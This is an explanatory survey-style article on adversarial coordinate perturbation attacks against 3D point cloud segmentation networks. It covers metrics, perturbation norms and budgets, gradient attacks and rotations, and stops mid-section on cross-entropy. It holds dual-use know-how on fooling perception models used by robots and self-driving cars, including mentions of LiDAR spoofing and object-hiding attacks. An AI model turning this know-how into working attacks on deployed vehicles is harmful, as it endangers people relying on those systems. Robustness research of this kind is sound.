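# Adversarial robustness of 3D point cloud segmentation under coordinate perturbations

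## What does it mean to attack a segmentation model by moving points?

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, the raw output of laser scanners and depth cameras. Segmentation gives every point a class label, such as wall, chair or car, and robots and self-driving cars use the labels to identify what surrounds them. Neural networks segment ordinary scans well, but they can do much worse when someone shifts the points by small, carefully chosen distances. Researchers who study adversarial robustness want to know how small those shifts can be and still cause errors, and what, if anything, protects a model against them.

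*PointNet* (Qi, Su et al., 2016) treats a point cloud as an unordered set in which each point is a vector of x, y and z coordinates, plus any extra channels such as colour or surface normal. In an image, an attacker changes the values stored in a fixed grid of pixels, but a point cloud has no grid, so the positions themselves are data that an attacker can edit.

Object classification gives a whole point cloud one label, such as "chair". Semantic segmentation labels every point of a scene, and part segmentation labels every point of a single object with the part it belongs to, such as a chair's leg or seat. For n points and m classes, a segmentation network outputs n × m scores. A common input size for indoor scenes is 4,096 points with 13 classes, so the network outputs 53,248 scores and uses them to choose a label for each of the 4,096 points.

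The labels a model gives to different points depend on one another, because most networks compute a point's features partly from the points around it. An attacker can therefore change a point's label by moving only its neighbours. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* that this dependence also makes the outcome harder to control, because a move that pushes one label towards the attacker's goal may push another away from it.

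### How the models use coordinates

PointNet passes each point separately through the same small network, then takes the maximum of each feature over all the points. These maxima form one vector describing the whole cloud, which the segmentation version appends to each point's own features before scoring that point. Moving a point changes its own input, but it affects the other points' scores only if it changes one of the maxima.

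*PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) added local structure. The network picks spread-out points as centres by repeatedly choosing the point farthest from those already chosen. It gathers the points within a fixed radius of each centre, rewrites their coordinates relative to that centre and runs a small PointNet on the group. It repeats this on fewer and fewer points. To label the full cloud, it then passes the features back to the original points, giving each one an average of the features at its three nearest sampled points, with closer points weighted more.

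*DeepGCNs* (Li, Müller and colleagues, 2019) introduced ResGCN-28, a 28-layer graph network that treats points as nodes and connects each to its neighbours. The first layer finds neighbours by their distance in space. The search is dilated. With a dilation rate of d, the network sorts the k × d nearest points by distance and keeps every d-th one, so that the k neighbours cover a wider area. Later layers search by similarity of learned features instead, so two points can be neighbours even if they are far apart in the room.

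RandLA-Net is a network for very large scenes. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2019) found that farthest point sampling takes up to 200 seconds for a cloud of a million points, while random sampling takes 0.004 seconds, so their network discards points at random between layers. To make up for the lost detail, it finds each point's 16 nearest neighbours and encodes position in four forms: the point's coordinates, the neighbour's coordinates, the difference between them and the distance. A learned attention step then weights the neighbours.

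Sparse voxel networks first place the points on a 3D grid. *3D Semantic Segmentation with Submanifold Sparse Convolutional Networks* (Graham, Engelcke and van der Maaten, 2017) presented an early one for segmentation, and *4D Spatio-Temporal ConvNets* (Choy, Gwak and Savarese, 2019) generalised the approach as Minkowski networks. Dividing each of a point's coordinates by the cell size and rounding down gives the index of its cell. Convolution then runs only over occupied cells, skipping the empty space that makes up most of a scan.

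*Point Transformer V3* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also starts from a grid. It replaces the exact nearest-neighbour search, which took 28% of the previous version's running time, with sorting the points along a space-filling curve, a path that visits every cell of the grid and keeps most nearby cells close together in the order. The network cuts the sorted list into patches of 1,024 points and computes attention within each patch. A sparse convolution before each attention layer supplies information about position.

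### The datasets

Most experiments on indoor scenes use S3DIS, which contains scans of 271 rooms in six areas, with 13 classes such as table, floor and wall. It has 695,878,620 points, all coloured, according to a follow-up to the ResGCN-28 paper, also titled *DeepGCNs* (2019). ScanNet has 1,513 indoor scenes and also includes colour, but the PointNet++ experiments used only geometry, for a fair comparison with an earlier method that did the same.

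The outdoor dataset Semantic3D has 30 clouds of over 100 million points each, labelled with eight classes. Its points carry colour and the intensity of the reflected laser light. SemanticKITTI, also outdoor, consists of road scans from a laser scanner on a car, with roughly 100,000 points per cloud and intensity but no colour. The usual choice for part segmentation is ShapeNet-Part, which has 16,881 shapes in 16 categories and 50 part labels. It has no colour either, so a network trained on it has little besides geometry to use. Colour matters a good deal for coordinate attacks because a model that has it, as on S3DIS, can in principle fall back on it when a point's position is wrong.

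### Accuracy and mIoU

Accuracy is the share of points with the correct label. It favours large classes, and since a room is mostly wall, floor and ceiling, a model can score well while missing the small objects. The usual correction is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, let TP be the number of points that the model correctly gives that class, FP the number it wrongly gives that class, and FN the number of points of that class that it misses. Then

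IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

and mIoU is the mean of this over all classes. Xu and colleagues write aIoU for the same thing.

Suppose a model correctly labels ten points, nine of wall and one of door. If an attacker makes it label the door point as wall, accuracy is still 90%, but the IoU is 9/10 for wall and 0 for door, so mIoU falls from 100% to 45%. If the attacker instead makes it label one wall point as door, accuracy is again 90%, but mIoU is about 69% (8/9 for wall and 1/2 for door). Accuracy is also higher than mIoU in real results without any attacker. PointNet reached 78.62% accuracy and 47.71% mIoU on S3DIS, and Point Transformer V3 reached 91.67% and 73.43% on Area 5, the part of S3DIS that researchers most often hold out for testing.

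The averaging method can change these numbers a lot. On ShapeNet-Part, mIoU is computed for each shape separately, and a part that appears in neither the true labels nor the prediction counts as an IoU of 1. If a chair has no arms but "arm" is one of four possible chair parts, a single point wrongly labelled "arm" takes that part's IoU from 1 to 0 and the shape's mIoU from 100% to just under 75%. Scene scores have a similar problem. Xu and colleagues average over individual clouds, and the drops they report imply a starting value of about 80% for ResGCN-28 on S3DIS, where the model's published mIoU is 60%. They also chose clouds on which the model already did reasonably well, so the averaging probably explains only part of the difference. A fall in mIoU is hard to interpret without knowing the starting value and how the mIoU was computed.

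### What the attacker wants and knows

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong while still looking much like the original. An attack on a classifier can aim for any label other than the true one (an untargeted attack) or for a particular label the attacker chooses (a targeted attack). A segmentation model labels each of thousands of points, so these goals need restating. Xu and colleagues gave the two versions that this literature mostly uses.

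A performance degradation attack is meant to make the model mislabel as many points as possible, whatever the wrong labels are. Xu and colleagues count the attack as complete when accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, roughly 1 in 13 on S3DIS and 1 in 8 on Semantic3D.

An object hiding attack tries to make the model give an object's points a label the attacker has chosen, for instance labelling a bookcase as wall. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of success because it doesn't distinguish a bookcase labelled "wall" from one labelled "chair". Xu and colleagues therefore also report the share of attacked points that end up with the intended label, and separately the accuracy on all the other points. The attacker wants the accuracy on the other points to stay high, since widespread errors around the hidden object are easy to notice. For a moving robot, hiding an object is arguably more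 worrying than disrupting the whole segmentation, because errors everywhere may at least trigger a sanity check, while one missing obstacle in an otherwise sensible scene probably won't.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's structure and parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to move each point to do the most damage. These computations usually start from the logits, the raw scores for each class before the model turns them into probabilities. The class with the largest logit becomes the label, so an attacker needs only to push some other logit above the correct one. With black-box access, the attacker can't see the parameters but can still build adversarial examples on a different model and hope that they carry over. Often they don't. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace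 Perspective* (2026) describes the perturbations of existing attacks on classifiers as closely tied to the gradients of the model that produced them, with limited effect on unfamiliar architectures. Xu and colleagues assume white-box access throughout. This assumption favors the attacker, so their results measure how fragile a model is more than they predict what a typical attacker could do.

### The coordinate-only condition

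Write each point as a pair (pᵢ, cᵢ), where pᵢ holds the three coordinates and cᵢ holds everything else, such as colour or intensity. A coordinate perturbation replaces

(pᵢ, cᵢ) with (pᵢ + rᵢ, cᵢ)

for every point i in a set T that the attacker may move. Each rᵢ is a displacement made up of three numbers. Points outside T stay where they are, and the cloud has as many points afterwards as before. Some limit on the size of the displacements has to come with this, or the attacker could simply scatter the room.

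The formula excludes several related attacks. Adding or deleting points can work well against classifiers, but it changes the number of points, which a simple count may reveal. Recolouring points changes cᵢ and leaves pᵢ alone. Surveys of attacks on classifiers tend to list only adding, removing and moving points, as *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) does, presumably because the standard object datasets have no colour to change.

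PointNet and several later models describe each S3DIS point with nine numbers: three coordinates, three colour values and three values for the point's position relative to the room, scaled from 0 to 1. The relative position is computed from the coordinates, so if an attacker moves a point and its relative position stays fixed, the model's input is inconsistent. An attack on the raw scan would change both, while an attack on the prepared input may change only one. Two experiments described as perturbing "coordinates only" may therefore change different inputs.

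### Where the field came from

The first attacks of this sort targeted classifiers. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) attacked PointNet on ModelNet40, a set of computer-made objects in 40 categories. They moved existing points in some experiments and added new ones in others, including small clusters shaped like balls or miniature airplanes. Moving points within an acceptable perturbation budget was enough to make the network output the label they chose every time. PointNet's designers had shown in theory and by experiment that it tolerates missing points and random noise, so it had looked like a hard target. Xiang and colleagues remarked that their algorithms would be easy to extend to segmentation, but did not try.

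Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, also attacked PointNet++. Ten steps along the gradient changed the labels of 90.1% of the objects that PointNet had classified correctly and 96.4% of those that PointNet++ had, so the more elaborate network was no safer. In another test, they let points slide only along the object's surface, which changed their spacing but not the shape. This still changed about a quarter of the labels on each network, although a person would see the same object before and after.

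Attacks on segmentation models came later than attacks on classifiers. When Xu and colleagues began comparing PointNet++, ResGCN-28 and RandLA-Net, they knew of only one earlier attack on a point cloud segmentation model, by Zhu and colleagues, who had moved points in scans from a single outdoor dataset. The scans came from LiDAR, the laser scanning that most self-driving cars use. A year later, *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (2022) extended coordinate attacks to sparse voxel networks on ScanNet, S3DIS and SemanticKITTI, with limits stated in metres. There is still little research on attacking segmentation models compared with classifiers. Success rates from classifiers don't carry over directly, because attacking segmentation means changing thousands of labels that depend on each other instead of one label for a whole object.

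### Who could move the points?

The simplest candidate for the attacker is someone who can alter the data in software, either between the sensor and the model or in a stored file. This person can set every rᵢ freely, to any precision. Xiang, Liu, Xu and their colleagues reproduce this situation in their experiments. Someone with this access could often do something cruder, such as replacing the labels, so moving points subtly makes sense mainly where somebody inspects the data.

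An attacker outside the system has to work through the sensor. They can spoof it by shining a laser at the scanner so that it records returns at the wrong distance, or they can put a physical object in the scene. *3D Adversarial Augmentations* mentions earlier work that placed specially shaped meshes on the roofs of cars. Xu and colleagues list both methods, along with adversarial patches, as ways to cause a collision or a sudden stop, although their own experiments edit recorded data. An object on a roof intercepts laser pulses that would otherwise have travelled further, so some recorded points move, but only along the beam and only as far as the object's surface.

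## How is the size of a coordinate perturbation measured and limited?

A perturbation of n points consists of 3n numbers, one for each axis of each point. To limit its size, researchers have to reduce these to a single number. They use several measures, and which of two perturbations is larger often depends on the measure.

### Norms

Most experiments use a norm, which combines the displacements themselves. Let rᵢ = (dxᵢ, dyᵢ, dzᵢ) be the displacement of point i. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate:

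L∞ = maxᵢ max(|dxᵢ|, |dyᵢ|, |dzᵢ|).

An L∞ budget of ε lets an attacker move each point anywhere inside a cube that extends ε in both directions along each axis from the point's original position. The corners of the cube are farthest away, at √3ε (about 1.73ε). All the points can move at once, so a flat wall can become a rough layer 2ε thick.

A per-point L2 limit applies to the straight-line distance that each point moves:

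‖rᵢ‖₂ = √(dxᵢ² + dyᵢ² + dzᵢ²) ≤ ε for every i.

This replaces the cube with a ball, so every direction costs the same. It prevents outliers just as the L∞ limit does.

The whole-cloud L2 norm adds up the squared displacements of all the points:

L2 = √(‖r₁‖₂² + ‖r₂‖₂² + … + ‖rₙ‖₂²).

A whole-cloud L2 limit lets the attacker move a few influential points a long way while barely moving the rest. Liu and colleagues noticed that this creates outliers. They still preferred the two L2 limits to L∞, because their L∞ attack used only the sign of each gradient component and so left each point few directions to move in. In preliminary tests on classifiers, all three limits gave similar success rates but changed the objects' appearance in different ways. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, also found that whole-cloud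 L2 attacks concentrate on a few key points, while L∞ attacks disturb the whole cloud.

L0 is the number of points that move. It doesn't limit how far they move, so a point that moves across the room counts the same as one that moves a millimetre.

The following comparison uses a cloud of 4,096 points.

| Measure | All 4,096 points move 0.01 on every axis | 40 points move 0.1 on one axis |
|---|---|---|
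| L∞ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Largest per-point L2 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| Whole-cloud L2 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| L0 | 4,096 | 40 |

The perturbation of 40 points is larger by the first two measures and smaller by the last two. However, an attack that moves only a few points can also produce the larger whole-cloud L2. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on objects with 1,024 points, an attack that picked one point in each of ten rounds and moved it a long way had an average whole-cloud L2 of 2.6, compared with 0.7 for an attack that could move every point a little.

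The whole-cloud norm also grows with the number of points. If every coordinate in a cloud of n points changes by ε, the norm is ε√(3n). A change of 0.01 to every coordinate gives 0.55 for 1,024 points and 3.5 for the 40,960 points that RandLA-Net takes from an indoor scene, although the two clouds may look equally disturbed.

None of these norms depends on how the points move relative to one another. Suppose 400 neighbouring points on a wall each move 1 cm. If they all move inwards, they form a shallow dent. If they move in and out at random, the wall becomes rough, and if they slide along the wall towards one another, they form a clump and leave a gap. Each of the four norms has the same value in all three cases.

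### Distances between sets of points

Chamfer and Hausdorff distances compare the two clouds as shapes, without using the fact that each moved point has an old position. For each point y of the perturbed cloud P′, find the distance to the nearest point of the original cloud P:

d(y, P) = min over x in P of ‖y − x‖₂.

The Chamfer distance is the average of d(y, P) over all points y in P′, and the Hausdorff distance is the maximum. Xiang and colleagues used both for points they added to an object, since an added point has no original position, and used an ordinary norm for moved points. Their Chamfer and Hausdorff distances square each d(y, P), so a point 0.1 away counts as 0.01. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) leaves the distances unsquared. Two papers can therefore report very different Chamfer distances for the same perturbation.

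A moved point's distance from the original cloud is at most the distance it moved. In the comparison above, the unsquared Chamfer distance is therefore at most 0.017 when all the points move and at most 0.001 when 40 move. The Hausdorff distance is at most 0.017 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

The Chamfer distance is an average, so a single outlier barely changes it. One point in 4,096 that ends up 0.5 from the surface adds only about 0.0001. The Hausdorff distance does reflect that outlier, but it would be the same if a thousand other points had moved just as far.

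Both distances, in the one-sided form given here, can miss clumping. If an attacker moved half of a chair's points exactly onto the other half, every perturbed point would coincide with an original one, so both distances would be zero even if the seat had no points left. Also measuring from each original point to the nearest perturbed one would reveal the gap. Xiang and colleagues omitted that direction from their Hausdorff distance because they left the original points where they were.

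Liu, Yu and Su measured the distance from each perturbed point to the object's surface, which they rebuilt from the clean points as a triangle mesh. Moving a point along this surface therefore adds nothing to the measured distance. This measure makes sense if the aim is to preserve the object's shape, but it lets the attacker thin out some areas and crowd others.

Set distances also take a lot of memory for whole scenes. The direct method computes the distance from every perturbed point to every original one, or n² distances for n points. That is about a million for an object with 1,024 points, but ten billion for a road scan with 100,000, which take up 40 GB at four bytes each. In *Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of 3D Sparse Convolution Network*, Tao, Duan and colleagues (2021) reported that they could not run existing attacks with a distance penalty on scenes because of memory, and they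 compared their method with those attacks only on single objects. An attacker could save memory by searching only near each point, but a norm avoids the problem because it compares each point only with its own original position.

### Why budgets from different papers rarely compare

The physical size of a 0.05 budget depends on the coordinate scale, which differs between models. According to Xu and colleagues, ResGCN-28 takes coordinates from -1 to 1 and PointNet++ takes coordinates from 0 to 3. Others use metres. Multiplying a budget by the real length of an axis and dividing by its scaled length converts the budget to real units.

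The physical distance that a perturbation budget allows depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If a chair about 1 m tall has its farthest point 60 cm from the centre, and that distance is scaled to 1, a budget of 0.05 is 3 cm, roughly the thickness of a chair leg. For a block of a room that is 1 m wide, 1 m deep and 3 m high, the same budget allows 2.5 cm sideways and 7.5 cm up or down if the model scales each axis separately to run from -1 to 1. If the model scales all three axes by the same factor so that the height runs from -1 to 1, the budget is 7.5 cm in every direction. If that factor makes the height run from 0 to 3 instead, it is 5 cm.

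Budgets differ even among papers on single objects. Sun and colleagues tested L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.075 on coordinates between -1 and 1. *AdvPC* (2019) used L∞ budgets up to 0.75 and L2 budgets up to 7, partly so that its attacks would reach 100% success on the targeted model. With the scaling used for the chair, 0.75 is 45 cm. An attacker who can change coordinates that much could replace the chair with another object, so a high success rate is to be expected.

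This problem of scale led Xu and colleagues to choose L0 for coordinates. A colour channel always runs from 0 to 255, but the range of the coordinates depends on the cloud and the model, so they considered L2 and L∞ unsuitable. L0 counts the points moved, so it stays the same however a model rescales the room. They also switched their colour attack to L0 so that they could compare the two. However, L0 ignores how far each point moves, which is a serious drawback when measuring an attack that works by moving points. Under L0, moving 4,096 points by a millimetre counts as a perturbation about a hundred times larger than moving 40 points across the room.

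Budgets are easier to compare when they are set in physical units or relative to point spacing. For scenes, Tao and colleagues used budgets of 0.5 to 5 cm indoors and 1 to 10 cm on roads. In their work on classifiers, Liu and colleagues tried limiting each displacement to the average distance between neighbouring points in the clean cloud, so that the limit scales with the object. On PointNet, this reduced the success rate of their strongest attack from 90.1% to 77.0%. The limit also depends on scan density, so a sparse scan would allow larger movements than a dense scan of the same room.

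### Hard limits and soft penalties

One way to limit a perturbation is to set a hard limit ε on its size D, so that any perturbation with D ≤ ε is allowed. The attack takes a step to increase the model's error and, if the result is over the limit, moves it to the nearest allowed perturbation, an operation called projection. For L∞, projection clips each coordinate change to [−ε, ε]. For per-point L2, it shortens any displacement longer than ε to length ε, and for whole-cloud L2, it shrinks all the displacements by the same factor. For a limit of k moved points, it keeps the k longest displacements and returns the other points to their original positions.

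A soft penalty puts the size into the objective instead. Xiang and colleagues minimise

f(P′) + λ × D(P, P′),

where f measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen label, and reaches zero when it does. The weight λ sets the price of displacement. If it is high, the perturbations stay small but more attacks fail. Since a good value differs from one cloud to the next, Liu, Yu and Su searched for it by repeated halving of an interval.

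A hard limit is better for comparing models, because every model is tested under the same limit and one can plot accuracy against ε. A penalty is better for finding a small perturbation that fools a model on a particular cloud, but its success rate means little without the sizes of the perturbations, since a 100% success rate with large displacements might be less impressive than 80% with small ones.

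An attacker who uses a penalty may still want to keep coordinates within some range. Clipping them at every step can interfere with the optimiser, so many attacks use a change of variable. Instead of choosing a displacement r directly, the optimiser chooses an unrestricted number w and sets

r = ε × tanh(w).

The function tanh always lies between -1 and 1, so r always stays between -ε and ε. More generally, a + (b − a)(tanh(w) + 1)/2 always lies between a and b. A drawback is that tanh flattens near its limits. At w = 3, the displacement has reached 99.5% of ε, but the slope is only about 1% of its value at w = 0, which gives the optimiser little information about whether to reduce the displacement.

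The range also has to be narrow to limit the perturbation much. In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations*, Liu and colleagues set r = tanh(w) for objects that fit in a sphere of radius 1, so each coordinate could change by as much as the object's radius. Almost all of the limit on the perturbation came from the penalties on Chamfer distance and L2. Xu and colleagues used the general formula to keep values within the range that the model accepts, so a point could move from one side of the block to the other but could not leave it.

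In the norm-unbounded attack, Xu and colleagues add a smoothness penalty. For each point of the perturbed cloud, it sums the distances to that point's ten nearest neighbours:

S = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ‖₂, where j runs over the ten nearest neighbours of i.

The sum covers all the points, including those the attacker does not perturb, and has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the term that measures the attack's success. A point that drifts 0.5 from everything else adds about 5 to S, so the penalty discourages outliers. This matters more when D is L0, because a count gives the optimiser no gradient, and the smoothness penalty is then the only term that penalises a long coordinate move more than a short one.

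S is, however, a rather crude measure of how well the attack preserves a surface. It doesn't compare the perturbed cloud with the original. A wide, shallow dent hardly changes the distances between neighbours, so it adds almost nothing to S. Clumping reduces S, so the penalty favours it.

### When is a perturbation imperceptible?

Papers on these attacks often call the perturbations imperceptible, usually on the basis of pictures. Tao and colleagues judged L∞ budgets of 0.5 and 1 cm imperceptible on indoor scenes, and 1 and 2 cm on road scans. But on single objects scaled to a sphere of radius 1, they could see the perturbation at every budget they tried, the smallest of which was 0.02. On the chair described earlier, 0.02 is 1.2 cm, about the same as the larger indoor budget. A change of that size may be easy to see when the chair fills the picture but too small to see in a picture of a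 whole room.

The direction in which a point moves also matters. Tang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field*, argue that people notice points leaving the surface more than they notice the displacement itself. Their attack uses a denoising neural network to pull each perturbed point back towards the surface. On PointNet, this reduced the average whole-cloud L2 from 0.72 to 0.37 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.0052 to 0.0036, while the attack still succeeded every time.

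In one comparison of seven attacks on PointNet, the ranking of the attacks by perturbation size depended heavily on the measure. All seven fooled the network on every object. GeoA³, which tries to preserve the local curvature of the surface, had the largest L2 of the seven, at 1.31, but the third-smallest Hausdorff distance, at 0.005. A plain iterative gradient attack had an L2 of only 0.79 but the largest Hausdorff distance, at 0.056. In the pictures, the gradient attack is the one with obvious outliers, despite its smaller L2.

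This supports the idea that L2 is a poor guide to what people see. It doesn't establish which measure is a good one, because Tang and colleagues relied on six formulas and a few pictures and did not test human viewers. In this literature, "imperceptible" mostly means small by the chosen measure. For a robot that labels its scans with nobody watching, human perception may not be the right standard.

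### Rotations and other isometries

An attacker can also move every point a long way without changing the shape at all. An isometry is a transformation that preserves all distances between points:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ = ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Rotations, reflections and shifts of the whole cloud are isometries, which means they preserve the distances between points. An attacker limited to isometries cannot move points individually. To rotate a cloud of 4,096 points, the attacker chooses three angles instead of 12,288 coordinate changes.

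Displacement norms make rotations look like large perturbations. A rotation by an angle θ moves a point at distance ρ from the axis by 2ρ sin(θ/2). For ρ = 1, a quarter turn moves the point by 1.41, and even 2.81° moves it by 0.049, about as much as a typical L∞ budget for single objects. A limit on the angle describes a rotation much better than a limit on displacement.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, tested rotations on four classifiers, including PointNet and PointNet++. Their attack uses no gradients. It divides the possible angles into ranges and samples more often from those that have already caused misclassifications. With up to ten attempts per object, it succeeded on 96% to 98% of the ModelNet40 objects that the models had classified correctly. Part of this success comes from a gap in the training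 data, which included objects turned about one axis but none tipped over. Training PointNet on arbitrary rotations made the attack less successful, but when every training object was rotated, average accuracy on ordinary objects fell to 69%.

The attack fooled PointNet far less often when the rotations were small. It succeeded on 70% of objects with angles of up to 11.25° about each axis, and on 5% with angles of up to 2.81°.

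Zhao and colleagues also report 95.5% success within that smallest range, which they call imperceptible, for a second attack that deforms the object as well as rotating it. The attack multiplies every point by a matrix A and penalises the largest relative change in squared length, σ(AᵀA − I), which is zero for an isometry. The average penalty in this test was 0.287, which allows lengths to grow by up to 13% or shrink by up to 16%. In the worst case, one direction stretched to nearly twice its length. The stretching will often be perceptible, even if the rotation isn't.

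Zhao and colleagues attacked only classifiers, though they expected their methods to extend easily to segmentation. They used ShapeNet-Part, but only to test classification of whole objects. A segmentation model might well react differently, because a tilt leaves each point's nearest neighbours in space unchanged but alters its height, which helps to tell a floor from a table. If a room tilts by 2.81°, a floor point 4 m from the axis rises or falls by about 20 cm. Limiting each point's movement to a few centimetres would rule this out, but a robot could produce the same scan by driving onto a shallow ramp or carrying a badly calibrated sensor.

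## How do gradient-based attacks decide where each point goes?

A perturbation budget limits how far the points can move, but the attacker still has to choose a direction for each one. A scene has thousands of coordinates, far too many to adjust by trial and error, so most attackers calculate the directions from the model's gradients.

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) lists the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) as the most common ways of doing this. Both come from research on images.

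Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the coordinates of point i. It has three components, which give the rate at which the loss rises as the point moves along each axis. After small displacements rᵢ, the loss is approximately

L(P) + Σᵢ gᵢ · rᵢ,

where gᵢ · rᵢ multiplies the matching components and adds the results. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible, and the best displacements depend on how the budget measures size.

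### FGSM, its iterated form and PGD

FGSM takes a single step:

rᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ).

The sign function replaces each positive component with 1 and each negative one with -1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Under an L∞ budget, each coordinate may change by up to ε regardless of the others. As long as the linear approximation of the loss holds, the best choice is therefore to change each one by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The approximation gets worse with distance, so a gradient measured at a point's original position may be misleading by the time the point has moved 5 cm.

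The iterated form takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

pᵢ ← pᵢ + α × sign(gᵢ).

*Overlap-Aware Feature Learning for Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to attack models that segment LiDAR scans. In its version, only the number of steps limits the total movement, so 50 steps of 0.01 could change a coordinate by 0.5.

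PGD adds a projection after each step to bring the cloud back within the allowed budget. Attackers usually take more steps than are needed to reach the limit, so a point that has reached one face of its allowed cube can then slide along that face or turn back as the gradient changes.

PGD also usually starts from a random position within the budget instead of the clean cloud. The loss has many local peaks, and starting from the same position always leads to the same one. With several random starts, the attacker can keep the most damaging result. When Sun and colleagues measured how quickly PGD raised the loss of different versions of PointNet, they averaged 100 runs from random starts so that a single start would not skew the comparison.

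### Signs and normalised gradients

The sign rule discards the relative sizes of the gradient's components. Normalising the gradient keeps them:

pᵢ ← pᵢ + α × gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖₂.

This is the best step under a per-point L2 limit, because it spends the whole distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

For a point with gradient (3, 4, 0) and a step size of 0.01, the sign rule moves the point by (0.01, 0.01, 0), a distance of about 0.014. The normalised rule moves it by (0.006, 0.008, 0), a distance of exactly 0.01. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.07 for the sign rule and 0.05 for the normalised rule, but the sign rule's rise is larger only because it moves the point farther. Per unit of distance, the predicted rise is slightly larger for the normalised rule, at 5 compared with 4.95.

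The two directions differ by only 8° here, but they differ much more when the gradient lies almost along one axis. With a gradient of (100, 1, 1), the sign rule moves the point by (0.01, 0.01, 0.01), about 54° away from the gradient. Suppose this point is on a wall and the second axis is perpendicular to the wall. The sign rule moves the point as far off the wall as it does along the first axis, which roughens the surface even though the movement off the wall contributes only about 1% of the predicted rise in the loss.

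Normalising each point's gradient separately gives every point the same step length, however little that point affects the loss. Dividing by the norm of the whole cloud's gradient instead gives influential points longer steps. If a second point has gradient (0.3, 0.4, 0), the sign rule moves it by (0.01, 0.01, 0), the same as the first point. Per-point normalisation moves it by (0.006, 0.008, 0), and whole-cloud normalisation moves it a tenth as far as the first point.

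Whole-cloud normalisation also makes how far each point moves depend on the number of points. If all points have equally large gradients, a step of 0.01 moves each point by only 0.00016 in a cloud of 4,096 points, and by 0.00003 in a road scan of 100,000. Chen and colleagues divide the gradient by its L2 norm in their PGD rule, and they seem to take that norm over the whole scan. If so, their step size is not comparable with that of a sign-based attack.

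Whole-cloud normalisation, like a whole-cloud L2 limit, can produce outliers because the same few influential points repeatedly take long steps. The sign rule spreads the movement more evenly. Neither rule uses information about the surface, so only the budget keeps points close to it. *PWAVEP* (2026) describes early FGSM and PGD attacks on point clouds as often leaving conspicuous outliers detached from the object.

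The name PGD covers both kinds of step. Xu and colleagues use the sign of the gradient in their PGD attack on segmentation models, while Chen and colleagues use the normalised gradient. PGD results in two papers may therefore come from attacks that move the points quite differently.

### Carlini-Wagner attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses a soft penalty instead of a fixed budget. It minimises

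D(R) + λ × f(P + R),

where R is the perturbation. D and f have the same meaning as in the soft penalty described earlier, but λ now multiplies f instead of D.

Suppose D is the sum of the squared displacements. At a minimum, the two terms balance for every point, which gives

rᵢ = −(λ/2) × (gradient of f for point i).

Each displacement is therefore proportional to the point's influence on f. A point with ten times the gradient of another ends up ten times as far from its original position.

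Once the attack succeeds, f is zero and only D has a gradient, which pulls the points back towards their original positions until the model is about to give the correct label again. The final cloud usually lies just past the boundary between two labels, so the perturbation is small, but a slight further change may undo the attack.

Attackers usually minimise this objective with Adam, an optimiser also used to train networks. For each coordinate, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and steps by α × m/√v in the direction that reduces the objective. On the first step, after Adam corrects for having started both averages at zero, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so every coordinate moves as far as it would in a sign step. Later, a coordinate whose gradient keeps changing sign has a small m compared with √v, so it hardly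 moves.

Searching for a good λ for each cloud takes a lot of computation. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) optimises perturbations of single objects as Xiang and colleagues did, with ten search rounds of 500 Adam steps each. That is 5,000 gradient computations per object, a hundred times as many as in a 50-step PGD attack.

### What changes when every point has a label

A segmentation loss is a sum over points, whereas a classification loss depends on a single label. The gradient for a point therefore combines its effect on its own label with its effect on the labels of all the points whose features depend on it. If moving a chair-leg point left would help change its own label but make its neighbours' labels harder to change, the gradient reflects only the net effect and may point right.

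This sum also changes which points an attack can move. In a PointNet classifier, points that supply none of the maxima have a gradient of exactly zero, so a gradient attack leaves them where they are. In the segmentation version, each point's own features also affect its prediction, so nearly every point has a nonzero gradient and can be moved.

Models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which for one point is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the true class. It makes a poor objective for a performance degradation attack, because the attacker can keep increasing it without causing any new errors. Reducing p from 0.01 to 0.0001 at a point that is already misclassified adds 4.6 to the loss. Reducing p from 0.6 to 0.4 at a point with only one plausible wrong label changes the predicted label, but adds only 0.4.

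The gradient has the same bias. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy pushes down the logit of the true class with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that class. This strength is close to 1 for points that are already badly wrong and close to 0 for points that are confidently right.

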